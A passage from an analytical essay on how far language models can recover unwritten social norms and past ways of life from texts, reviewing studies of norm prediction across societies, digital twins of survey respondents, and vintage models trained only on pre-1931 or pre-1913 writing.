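But this reply gives up a good part of the original view. Readers' sense-making still explains why GPT-3's answer about the pandemic is easy to identify with and why an engineer believed LaMDA, but it no longer explains why agents succeed. Someone who thinks the agent understands the website's code can accept nearly everything that is left, including that the ability came from human writing, shows in relevant steps and corrected mistakes, and may fail where the writing does. To this person, finding the fault and repairing it for the right reason is understanding the code. Durt would not call it understanding,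 on the grounds that the code means nothing to the agent. If both expect the agent to do the same things, their only disagreement about its skill with the code is over the word "understanding".

They also disagree about two substantive questions. One is whether anything has significance for the agent, which may be a question of fact even if no behaviour could settle it. The other is whether there is a limit to what co-text can replace. Durt thinks that any attempt to put all of the context into words would fall short. If he is right, participants should know some things that no amount of text would enable a model to predict or explain. He gives no tested example, but the neighbours' quarrel is the kind of case he needs, because both neighbours know what it is about and neither has ever put it into words.

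## How much of a community's understanding its texts contain

Most of what a community leaves unstated is less private than the cause of the neighbours' quarrel over the hedge. Hardly any Americans have written that one shouldn't whistle at a job interview, but many have written about interviews and about people who embarrassed themselves there, and a reader might infer the rule from these accounts. The views described so far differ on how much a language model can recover in this way, and several groups of researchers have measured it since 2025. They mostly ask a model to predict what people will say, so their results provide little evidence about whether it can state what an act means or take part in a practice as people do.

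### Reading in church

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, paired 37 kinds of behaviour, such as whistling and flirting, with 15 situations, such as a lift and a family dinner. Of the resulting 555 scenarios, each participant rated 50 on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). By coincidence, there were also 555 participants, all American. The researchers asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to estimate the average American rating of every scenario. Its estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the averages (R² = 0.89) and missed them by 0.68 points on average. No participant's ratings came that close to the averages. Three later models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were each more accurate than at least 98% of the participants.

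Beating every participant is less remarkable than it sounds, because the model estimated the average rating while each participant gave only their own. If the ratings of a scenario are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average distance between one rating and the mean is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. In this study σ was roughly 2 points, since about 40 people rated each scenario and the typical standard error was 0.32 (0.32 × √40 ≈ 2). A typical participant should therefore miss the average by about 1.6 points. Even someone who knows exactly what Americans think about chewing gum in class can miss it, because they give their own rating and may mind gum more than most people do.

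The average of n people's ratings should miss by about 1.6/√n, which comes to 0.68 when n is between five and six. So GPT-4.5 did about as well as five or six people pooling their ratings, which is good but far from superhuman. It beat every participant, not just most, because each participant's score was an average over 50 ratings, so lucky and unlucky ratings largely cancelled out. If all participants were equally erratic, their scores would typically differ from 1.6 by only about 0.17, and an estimator that clearly beat one of them would beat nearly all.

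Haggstrom (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, thinks the comparison between models and humans favours the humans, because what people say defines the right answer. But the right answer is what people say on average, and few individuals are average. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison better, arguing that someone who rates an act as inappropriate is reporting what she takes the shared norm to be, and so is estimating the same thing as the model. In the group's follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), 320 people explicitly estimated the average, as the models did. The six models still clearly outperformed the average person. Many people gave extreme answers, as if each act had to be either right or wrong.

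The follow-up also found that people's errors differ from one another, so pooling their estimates helps a great deal, whereas models make the same errors and gain little from pooling. Combining people's estimates with models' worked best. This doesn't show that people know something about norms that never got into the texts, because two estimators whose errors are unrelated will usually do better together even if neither has any special knowledge.

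The largest errors are more informative. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, while people rated it at 6.43. Strimling and colleagues suggest that participants took this to mean reading hymns and scripture, while the model treated it as being absorbed in a book. The error need not reflect a gap in the written record, since English literature has many scenes of congregations reading psalms. GPT-5, trained on the same sort of text, erred in the other direction, rating reading in church about 1.6 points too high. The difficulty was probably in predicting which kind of reading participants would have in mind from three words on a questionnaire. GPT-4.5 also rated waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.02, while people rated it at 7.72, but the three later models came within about a point of the human rating.

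All four models made some of the same errors, rating kissing at the cinema 1.5 to 3 points too high and mumbling there 2 to 3 points too low. Strimling and colleagues suspect that novels and films often show couples kissing at the cinema but seldom show the annoyance of the person behind them. People generally disapprove of mumbling, but during a film it is the considerate way to talk. If Strimling and colleagues are right about kissing, the texts misled the models by describing it often but unrepresentatively, as the tenants' letters would have misled a reader about the election.

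### Ninety societies

The American study covers one of the most written-about societies. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling asked four models about 150 scenarios in each of 90 societies. They compared the models' answers with a survey of 25,422 people, first reported in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025). Each scenario paired one of 15 behaviours with one of 10 situations, such as arguing at a party or kissing in a public park.

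A model can misjudge the size of such differences or their pattern. Suppose the survey averages for kissing in a park were −1, 0 and 1 in three societies. A model that estimated −0.4, 0 and 0.4 would rank the societies correctly but make them too similar. A model that estimated 1, −1 and 0 would have the right spread but rank the societies incorrectly. The first column of figures below measures size, as the spread of a model's estimates across societies divided by the spread in the survey. The second measures pattern, as the correlation between the model's estimates and the survey averages across societies, averaged over scenarios.

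| Model | Spread compared with survey | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society | Respondents beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 58% |

All four models predicted differences between societies less than half as large as those measured, and only weakly identified which societies were stricter about which acts. Within any one society, they could usually tell which acts people found more acceptable than others, but this takes little knowledge of that society. In *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, the survey's researchers write that people everywhere care about not harming others and about dignity on formal occasions, and mostly agree on which behaviour serves these ends. A model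 could therefore score quite well within each society even if it ignored the society's name.

The last column shows the share of respondents, averaged across societies, whose ratings were further from their society's average than the model's estimates. GPT-5 was closer to the average than 55% of respondents, compared with about 99% of the Americans in the earlier study. Part of the drop occurred because it rated acceptable and unacceptable acts too far apart on the scale. Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed the most respondents but had the lowest correlation across societies, so outperforming individuals is a poor guide to how accurately a model estimates differences between societies.

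The models' main failure is the low correlation, about 0.3, between their forecasts and the truth. Their shrinkage of the differences between societies has attracted more attention than it deserves, because some shrinkage makes forecasts more accurate. A forecaster who knew nothing about a society would do best to guess the world average for it, and so would show no differences at all. More generally, if forecasts correlate with the truth at r, the spread that minimises the squared error is r times the true spread. The models should therefore have shrunk the differences to about 0.3 of their real size, but they shrank them less than that.

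When Eriksson and colleagues left out the name of the society, three models gave answers closest to those they gave for the United States, and Claude's were closest to those it gave for Australia. This resembles Gadamer's hidden prejudgments, because the models' answers for an unnamed society reflected a particular one. The models were also more accurate for richer and more developed societies, but most of that advantage disappeared after the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, found a similar tilt in moral values when they compared models' estimates for 48 nations with survey data from 90,802 people. The estimates were more accurate for Western societies and inaccurately stereotyped others, especially in the Middle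 East.

### Why kissing was easier than talking

Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's estimates of how societies differ correlated with the survey at 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The other models were most and least accurate on much the same behaviours. The survey also asked people why someone might disapprove of a behaviour. The more often they answered that it was vulgar, the more accurate the models' estimates of which societies disapproved of it. Eriksson and colleagues first noticed this pattern with GPT-5, said in advance that they would look for it in the other three models, and found it in all of them.

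The researchers suggest that people discuss vulgar behaviour more openly in writing. Guidebooks warn couples not to kiss in the street, newspapers report arrests and parents write to complain, while nobody warns a visitor about talking. This fits the claim that a community leaves the obvious out of its texts. However, they studied only 15 behaviours and did not count how often people write about each one. Another explanation is that attitudes to kissing in public probably follow how religious or conservative a society is, so a model could guess them from general knowledge of the country, without any texts about kissing. The rules on chatting in a restaurant might not depend on anything so well known. Researchers could test these explanations by counting the mentions of each behaviour in a large collection of text and checking whether the counts still predict accuracy after controlling for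 religiosity.

What goes unwritten because it is obvious may also be narrower than critics have claimed. The models predicted fairly well how acceptable ordinary acts were within a society, but not how societies differed over them. A writer has to know two countries to say that people talk more freely on buses in one than in the other, and most people who write about buses know only one. Members of a community have difficulty noticing such differences, as Geertz said of Moroccans and their names, so written accounts of them depend on travellers and immigrants.

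Norms about handling objects may have left even fewer traces in texts. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) tests whether models can use norms of cleaning, tidying and serving to work out which object a speaker means. A guest who asks for a glass, for example, wants a clean one but doesn't need to say so. Even the strongest models tested struggled to use such norms consistently.

Eriksson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the models lack the knowledge or the questions failed to bring it out. Asking in the local language, which they tried for 16 societies, removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in spread and raised the correlations by between 0.04 and 0.12, but some of the added variation did not match the real differences between societies. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a useful comparison because people in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire,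 and no model correctly identified how the two differed, in English or in Arabic. A different scale and a more direct question changed little. These results make it less likely that poor questioning is the whole explanation, but a model might still have knowledge that a number alone doesn't show.

The models were no better at estimating how norms had changed. The researchers asked them to estimate what people would have said twenty years earlier and compared the implied changes with an older survey of 26 of the societies. Always answering that a norm had become looser would have been right 56% of the time. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 65%.

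Training on surveys may give a system information that ordinary text leaves out. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that learned from survey data, without interviews or individual records. It got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model. On questions it had not seen, from surveys of a familiar kind, about 4.5% of a group's answers would have to change to match its prediction, compared with 5.6% if the national figure were used for every group. The improvement is small, and it comes from asking people about what nobody has written down.

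### From groups to persons

A national average may also describe hardly anybody in the nation. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) found that human judgements vary within a country and do not reduce to one fixed national label. Language models may be well suited to predicting an average. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2026) examines them as aggregators of human opinion, which are more likely to accept a statement the more often people have endorsed it. A harder test is to give a model a record of one person and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. Researchers call such a model a digital twin.

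Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI system interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. The model then answered an established social survey as each person, and the researchers compared its answers with the person's own. Because people do not always answer consistently, the researchers divided the model's accuracy by the person's accuracy in repeating the same answers two weeks later. If someone repeats her answers to 80% of the questions and the model matches her original answers on 68%, the score is 85%. The first version of the study reported an average score of 85%, and the revised version reports 83% for interviews alone and 86% for interviews combined with surveys.

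A model given only people's demographic details, such as age and sex, scored 74%. Those details therefore account for most of the 83%, and two hours of conversation added nine points. Scores were lower for behaviour than for opinions. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that Park and colleagues' agents reached only 66% on economic games, in which people decide how to divide or risk money.

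Dividing a simulation's accuracy by people's own consistency can make a modest result look strong. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of 2,058 Americans from their answers to several hundred questions. The twins were 71.7% accurate on held-back questions, and people repeated their own answers with 81.7% accuracy, so the ratio is 88%. But random guessing was 59.2% accurate, partly because a near miss on a numerical scale earns most of the credit, so guessing would score 72% by the same ratio. The twins covered a little over half the distance between guessing and people's own consistency.

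Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article or accept hiring by algorithm. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins given only 14 demographic facts and 0.734 for a model given no information about the person. For each outcome, the study also measured the correlation between twins' and people's answers across people. This averaged 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographics alone. Several newer models did no better.

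Predictions can correlate better with people's answers without becoming more accurate. Suppose two people of similar background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, missing each by one point. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, also missing each by one point but correctly showing who felt less in control. The personal record helped the twins rank people a little better without bringing them closer to people's actual answers.

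Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people the twins stood for. The answers were also stereotyped, since they were closer still to those of the demographic twins. The twins represented educated, well-off and politically moderate people better than others. Their answers showed more trust in both other people and technology than those of their human counterparts. They were also too rational and too well informed.

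The last distortion had already appeared in the earlier study. Toubia and colleagues asked about a vaccine that carries a 5% risk of death but prevents a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct number, including the twins of people who did not know it.

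People tend to stick with whichever option somebody has already selected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. In Peng and colleagues' paper, the twins showed this effect strongly in a classic experiment from the literature but not in a new one, probably because the models' training texts described the classic experiment. If so, the models had learned a published fact about human behaviour without learning to behave that way where nobody had described it. This resembles Collins and Thorne's overshadowing, except that here the standard answer happened to be right.

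Kinzinger and Hartmann's newer twins did much better. They used a long-running German survey with 949 usable questions per person, built twins of 500 people with small open models, and reached an accuracy of 78.8% and, with a different model, a correlation of 0.59. Accuracy depended heavily on the amount of personal information, which in one set of tests raised it by almost 11 points over a model given none. But the researchers had drawn the test questions at random from the same survey as the personal record. Many concerned jobs, housing, migration and income, and fewer than 4% concerned attitudes, values and personality. Knowing that someone rents a small flat makes her other answers on housing easier to predict. The study shows that models can predict some of a person's survey answers from her other answers to the same survey, which doesn't contradict the weaker results on new kinds of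 question.

### Which expectations held

The results on American norms are the strongest evidence against Dreyfus's position. He expected a machine without human needs or a human body to fail to make sense of human concerns, but GPT-4.5 tracked them closely across hundreds of combinations that it is unlikely to have read about individually. The results also count against the simple claim that models must miss unwritten rules. People who never state a rule may still write about their embarrassment when somebody breaks it, and such records seem to be enough for a model to learn much of everyday conduct in a society that writes a great deal.

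Someone who thinks outsiders can succeed would have predicted this, and should also have expected errors to shrink as models improved. Some did, such as the one about waving to a friend. Errors about other societies did not clearly shrink, since GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5, though only GPT-5 worked through each question before answering. A defender can reasonably say that the evidence about those societies is thin and that every interpreter needs evidence, but this implies that existing texts leave out a good deal.

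The ninety-society study fits Collins's view better. If a group's collective tacit knowledge lives in its own talk, a model should be most accurate about what many groups share and least accurate about what sets one group apart, and this is what Eriksson and colleagues found. But a lack of text about little-documented societies would produce the same pattern even if every norm could be written down. Durt and colleagues' view, that models hold the patterns of people's language use, fits the results for the twins well. Such a system should capture what is typical well and what is individual poorly, and should reproduce effects that people have described more readily than those they have only exhibited. However, Durt and colleagues did not predict any of these results, and Kinzinger and Hartmann's twins show that models can depart from the typical when the record contains enough information.

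Taylor would have questioned the survey before questioning the models. One of its 15 behaviours was bargaining, his own example of a practice that some societies lack, and GPT-5's correlation for it was only 0.12. The researchers used 41 translated questionnaires. If "bargain" meant a friendly ritual in one place and an insult to the shopkeeper in another, the averages did not measure the same thing, and a model could fail to predict them without misunderstanding anyone. The researchers did check that the two halves of a society's respondents had similar averages. This shows that the differences between societies are stable, but they could also be stable if people in a society consistently misread the question.

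A better test would compare several kinds of outsider on the same task. Researchers could choose pairs of neighbouring towns, some with plenty of local writing and some with little, and let the residents write the questions, including some about matters they believe nobody has written down. The following would then estimate how each town's residents answer on average:

- a language model that has only the town's name;
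- the same model with the town's newspapers, letters and online discussions;
- people from elsewhere who have read the same material;
- people from elsewhere who have lived in the town for a year.

The score should depend on the differences between neighbouring towns, so that nobody can do well by knowing what people are like in general. If the newcomers succeeded where both the readers and the model failed, the texts would lack something that people pick up by living there, as Collins expects. If the readers succeeded and the model with the same texts failed, the knowledge would be in the texts and the fault in the model. If the model did as well as the newcomers, the case for outsiders would be much stronger, at least for prediction. (A machine that dealt with the residents for a year would be a different case, because it would be taking part.)

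Residents should also answer some questions in their own words and give reasons, since researchers cannot tell from an average rating of 6.43 whether people were thinking of hymns. Aarhus University's *Naturalistic Measure of Social Norms Alignment* (2026) proposes scoring such answers by measuring how closely any two responses to a social dilemma agree, whether they come from people or models. Researchers could use this method to check whether a model agrees with the residents as closely as the residents agree with one another. In the town with the hedge, they could also check whether the model's guess about the quarrel matched what either neighbour finally said.

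## Whether a past way of life can be recovered from its writings

Historians are all outsiders to the periods they study, and unlike ethnographers they can't go and live there. They also can't ask a congregation of 1740 whether "reading in church" made them think of hymns, as a researcher could ask the residents of a living town. This makes the past a fairly clean test of what outsiders can recover, since no historian has the advantage of having taken part.

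### Hindsight

Many historians have wanted to see a period as the people living in it saw it, an aim often called historicism. The nineteenth-century German historian Leopold von Ranke wanted to show the past "how it actually was", and the English philosopher R. G. Collingwood asked historians to reimagine what people had thought. In 1969 Quentin Skinner attacked historians of political thought who read the classics with present-day expectations. Inference Magazine's *Meaning and Understanding in the Mind of A Language Model* recounts that these historians looked for doctrines on whatever themes scholars of their own time considered mandatory, such as popular sovereignty.

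The usual objection is that the historian's present always affects how she understands the past. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, give the example of the Munich Agreement of 1938, which let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. A historian who studies it cannot set aside her knowledge of the world war and the Holocaust, so the crowds who cheered the agreement look deluded to her, although they had no way of knowing what would follow. Her present also affects which questions she thinks are worth asking, though for Gadamer that is part of any fusion of horizons.

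A vintage model is a language model trained only on texts written before a chosen date. Kocur (2026) points out in *Wieszcz-XIX* that such a model has no later knowledge to suppress. Using one might therefore remove hindsight, but it can't remove the influence of present-day questions, because people living now choose what to ask.

### Building a model from old paper

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions, all supposedly from before 1931. They chose that cutoff because works of that age are out of copyright in the United States.

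TypewriterLM has an earlier cut-off. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained this 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, the last year before the First World War. Almost 98% of the text comes from books in Harvard's libraries. The rest includes parliamentary debates and records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court.

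Göttlich and his colleagues at the University of Zurich named their models Ranke-4B, after the historian. According to a summary on daily.dev, each model has 4 billion parameters, the training data came to 80 billion tokens, and the training data cut-offs are 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. A researcher can ask the 1929 and 1933 models the same question about banks and see how texts written during the slump changed the answer.

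All this text began on paper, and scanning software misreads old print. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computation, a model trained on ordinary scanned text achieved 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI systems transcribed more accurately but sometimes inserted modern facts into the old texts.

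### How later material gets in

A library catalogue may give the wrong date for a book, and a reprint may carry a later editor's introduction. Catalogues also often date a periodical by its first issue, and Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's mistakes to this practice. *Mineral Resources of the United States* began in 1882, so a later volume that mentions the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 passed their filter. An early version of the model also had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

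Developers can search for words that suggest a text is modern, but these can mislead. Kocur, who built models from Polish texts of 1800 to 1918, found that "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, that a humorous piece of 1905 was set in 1953, and that scanning software had misread the year 1289 as 1989 in an encyclopedia. He kept unmistakable words such as "gestapo" on his list and treated dates as evidence only in combination with modern spelling. He also checked the files' sources and found 13 scans from collections that lend modern editions, though the catalogue's date field had flagged none of the scans.

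Levine and colleagues trained a program to recognise anachronistic documents by their word sequences. It missed some, and they report that talkie can reproduce a few details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. According to an online exchange between vintermann and DGoettlich (2025), the Ranke-4B team drops documents whose date is doubtful, uses the latest date if several are possible, and checks during training that the model learns facts from before the cut-off but not after it.

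These methods detect leaked facts, such as one about 1964, more easily than leaked attitudes, which are not tied to a date. Suppose a publisher reissued an 1890 novel in the 1950s with a preface that pities the heroine for having to give up her work. A model trained on this edition could absorb the pity without learning about any later events. Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 may have leaked into their model in ways their tests would not detect.

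### A modern grader

To turn the base version of talkie into a chat version, Levine and colleagues first trained it on question-and-answer pairs drawn from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model, judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie to give answers more like the ones Claude preferred. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between it and another Claude model.

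Claude was rating only how well talkie followed instructions, but that is hard to separate from how modern its opinions were. If a woman asks for advice about a quarrel with her husband, the answer in many manuals of 1900 would be to give way to him, and a modern grader may well mark that answer down as unhelpful. An earlier, smaller version of talkie came out of this training using numbered lists like those in internet articles, which are easy to notice, while modern opinions may be harder to spot. Levine and colleagues accept that the method inevitably makes the model's behaviour anachronistic.

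Luo and colleagues used a stricter rule, accepting an answer as training material only if every word in it, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this", came from a source passage written before 1913. However, Claude Opus wrote the questions for their first thousand examples, and a modern model helped choose which answers to keep. Old vocabulary also doesn't guarantee old opinions. Every word in "A wife owes her husband no obedience" was known in 1850, and a modern model that favoured such passages could change the balance of opinion in the training set without adding any new words.

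### Surprise, recall and a modern twin

The most common check on a cut-off is to measure how much later events surprise the model:

surprise = −log₂ p(text) / number of bytes in the text

A model's surprise at a description of an event is −log₂ p(text) divided by the description's length in bytes, where p(text) is the probability the model gives the description and a byte is roughly one letter. If a model gives a 100-byte sentence a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, its surprise is 1.2 bits per byte. Levine and colleagues measured this for nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*. Talkie's surprise rose after 1930, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. For events from 1700 to 2025, Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM's average surprise rose from 1.24 bits per byte before its cut-off to 1.60 after it, while a modern model's stayed roughly flat.

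This shows that the cut-offs are mostly real, but it is only weak evidence about whether the models think as people did. A model with a 1913 cut-off assigns a low probability to "television" because the word hardly appears in its training data, whatever the model has learned about family life.

Luo and colleagues also asked several models to explain 1,744 events and give their dates. By the stricter of two scoring rules, the chat version of talkie answered correctly for 34.5% of events before its cut-off, and the better version of TypewriterLM for 6.2%. Neither got more than 0.1% of later events right. This is better evidence for talkie than for TypewriterLM that the training texts contain little about later events. TypewriterLM recalls so few of the events its texts ought to cover that the texts may also cover many later events it cannot recall. TimeCapsuleLLM, a smaller model trained on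 London texts of 1800 to 1875, recalled no events from before or after its cut-off.

The wording of modern tests also puts vintage models at a disadvantage. In one test, a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. When Luo and colleagues rewrote some of the questions in 1800s prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, fell from 66% to 54% but remained well ahead.

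For a fairer comparison, Levine and colleagues built a second model with the same design and amount of computation as talkie, but trained it on web pages. Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, but removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested the twins with 866 questions whose answers came from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question described the writer whose answer the model should give. One asks how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist and physician, might have answered in 1922. Basu had written that Indians took the lead and founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his minute on the subject. One of the wrong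 answers comes from a British government report of 1882, which credits Macaulay. Both answers are authentic writing from the period, so a model that knew only how people wrote then could not choose between them.

Underwood and colleagues scored each model on which of the available answers it gave the highest probability. They also had the models write their own answers, which a Claude model compared with genuine passages and imitations.

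| Model | Scoring | Filling gaps | Writing in context | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (base version) | most probable answer | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Modern twin | most probable answer | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| talkie (chat version) | own answer | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | own answer | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

The first two rows are the best evidence so far that training on a period's texts gives a model something that the same amount of modern text does not. The models differ in their training texts, and the one trained on old texts assigned higher probability to the genuine answers. Part of its advantage is only familiarity with the period's style, though. On some tasks, modern models scored below chance because they assigned lower probability to authentic old prose than to a modern imitation.

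### Asking a modern model to play the part

In the last row of the table, a much simpler method appears to do best, which is to tell a powerful modern model whom to imitate. GPT-6 Astra's prose was also closer to the requested date, off by 4 years on average compared with nearly 13 for talkie's chat version. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 descriptions of the writer that belonged to other questions, its score for writing in context fell from 68.0 to 54.3, so it was not using the same Victorian voice for every question.

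Its successors still fall short of genuine passages. Underwood and colleagues set their scale so that genuine passages average 90, and no model scored above 71.7. The imitations exaggerate whatever differs most from the present, with too many "thees" and "thous" and women who are too pious. Reasoning models that had to choose between a genuine passage and one of their own weak answers picked the genuine one 71% to 84% of the time.

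Underwood and colleagues suggest, citing Gadamer in support, that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from more self-conscious reflection rather than from withholding knowledge of later history. Their results don't establish this, though the idea is attractive. GPT-6 Astra differs from talkie in much more than its knowledge of later history, and nobody has tested a vintage model of comparable ability. The model without hindsight performed better in the one comparison that held size constant.

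A modern model can also imitate a period's style more easily than its ignorance of later events. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that further training on a few hundred examples gives a modern model a fairly good period style but is unlikely to remove the risk of anachronism. Economists and forecasters have the same problem when they test a model on past events. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites work by Lopez-Lira and colleagues in which models recalled economic figures despite being told to respect a historical boundary. Zhang (2026) reports in *TEMPO* that such instructions fail when the forbidden knowledge bears causally on the question. For example, a modern model asked to assess the Munich Agreement as a diplomat of 1938 would have to set aside the facts that matter most to the answer. Zhang trained models to observe a cut-off, which reduced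 leakage of later knowledge from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%.

### What people thought in 1930

Hardly anyone has compared a vintage model's attitudes with those of real people. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) did so on a small scale in *Time Machine Experiments*. They turned old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman who takes a paid job when her husband can support the household, and had the vintage model talkie complete each with a verdict and a reason. Eight of the twelve sentences came from Gallup polls first held between 1936 and 1969. For five of those eight, talkie's usual verdict matched the majority answer in the earliest poll on that question.

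Tossing a coin for each verdict would match at least five of eight about 36% of the time. Gallup's polls also began only in 1935, and opinion may have changed by then. Yakura and colleagues therefore treat the agreement as evidence about the model's voice, not as a test against the opinion of its own time.

Their main experiment was about people today. In it, 240 people in Britain and America talked to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predicted its moral verdicts. Before and after, they rated from 1 to 7 how much people a hundred years ago had valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked to talkie, and only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who talked to GPT-5.5. About twenty minutes with talkie thus changed people's picture of 1930. That is a reason to check the model much more thoroughly, since the participants could not check it themselves.

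A single answer from talkie is very weak evidence of how common an opinion was in the period's writing. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports an answer that a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports an answer to another user that one should be expected in 1936. Both opinions existed in 1930, and a model that had learned the period's writing well should produce each some of the time. To learn how common either was, a researcher would have to ask many times and count the answers.

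Talkie's output doesn't represent the year 1930 alone either. Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) stresses that 1930 is only the date of the model's latest texts. The Decoder reported that talkie's picture of 2026 included steamships crossing from London to New York in ten days, although fast liners already crossed the Atlantic in about five by 1930. TypewriterLM, whose texts run from 1700 to 1913, similarly mixes word meanings from different periods. It defined "train" as cars drawn by a locomotive but "coach" as a vehicle drawn by two horses. People alive in 1913 had not been reading since 1700, and those who remembered a word's older sense usually knew that it was old.

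### Forecasting a new concept

Taylor's *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* gives a reason to think that even a perfect vintage model could not foresee much of what came after its period. Taylor argues that a human being is a "self-interpreting animal". How people understand themselves is part of what they are, so their lives change when they come to describe themselves in new concepts. Nobody can state that change beforehand in the old concepts. An astronomer, by contrast, can calculate where Mars will be in 2100 because the same few quantities that describe the planet now will still describe it then. Taylor concluded that understanding in the human sciences mostly comes after the event.

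The term "sexual harassment" came into use in the 1970s. A typist of 1930 whose employer kept touching her might have called it bad luck, or blamed herself. Once the term had spread, women could recognise that they had experienced the same thing, courts could rule on it and firms could write policies against it. A shrewd observer in 1930 might have predicted that more women would work in offices, and even that they would complain about their employers. But to predict a policy on sexual harassment, he would have had to form the concept himself, and others would have had to adopt it.

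The surprise curves of vintage models don't test this, because they don't separate new concepts from new names. "Sputnik" was a new word to most English readers in 1957, but novelists had imagined artificial moons in the nineteenth century. Researchers could describe later events in vocabulary from before 1931 and see how much of the surprise remained. A worse problem would remain, because any question containing the new concept gives the answer away. If the examiner asks whether firms will one day forbid sexual harassment, and explains what that means, she has already supplied the concept that Taylor says nobody could have formulated in advance.

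The model would therefore have to make hundreds of its own forecasts, and judges would check whether any matched later ways of life better than chance. A match would count heavily against Taylor, but only if no later texts had leaked into the training data, and talkie already contains some information about the Second World War. Failure would prove little, since the model might simply be weak. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Success would show that a model can form a radically new concept. However, general relativity describes the motion of planets, which doesn't depend on anyone accepting the theory, whereas a new way for people to describe themselves changes their lives only if they adopt it.

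Taylor's other claim, that understanding is easier afterwards, may be simpler to test. Levine and colleagues showed talkie some example programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked it to write new ones. It succeeded only with one-line programs and small changes to the examples. At best, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it correctly wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. A researcher could likewise explain sexual harassment to a clean vintage model and ask it to pick out cases in novels of the 1920s. If its choices matched those of present-day readers, it would have grasped a later concept without having lived through the change that produced it.

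### Who is missing from the record

*What Do Historical Language Models Model?* argues that vintage models represent surviving archives, not past minds. It distinguishes claims about texts, public discourse and populations. For example, a model might support the claim that novels of the 1890s usually punish an unfaithful wife. With a good range of newspapers and sermons, it might support the claim that respectable writers treated divorce as a scandal. To claim that most people disapproved of divorce, a historian needs evidence about those who published nothing.

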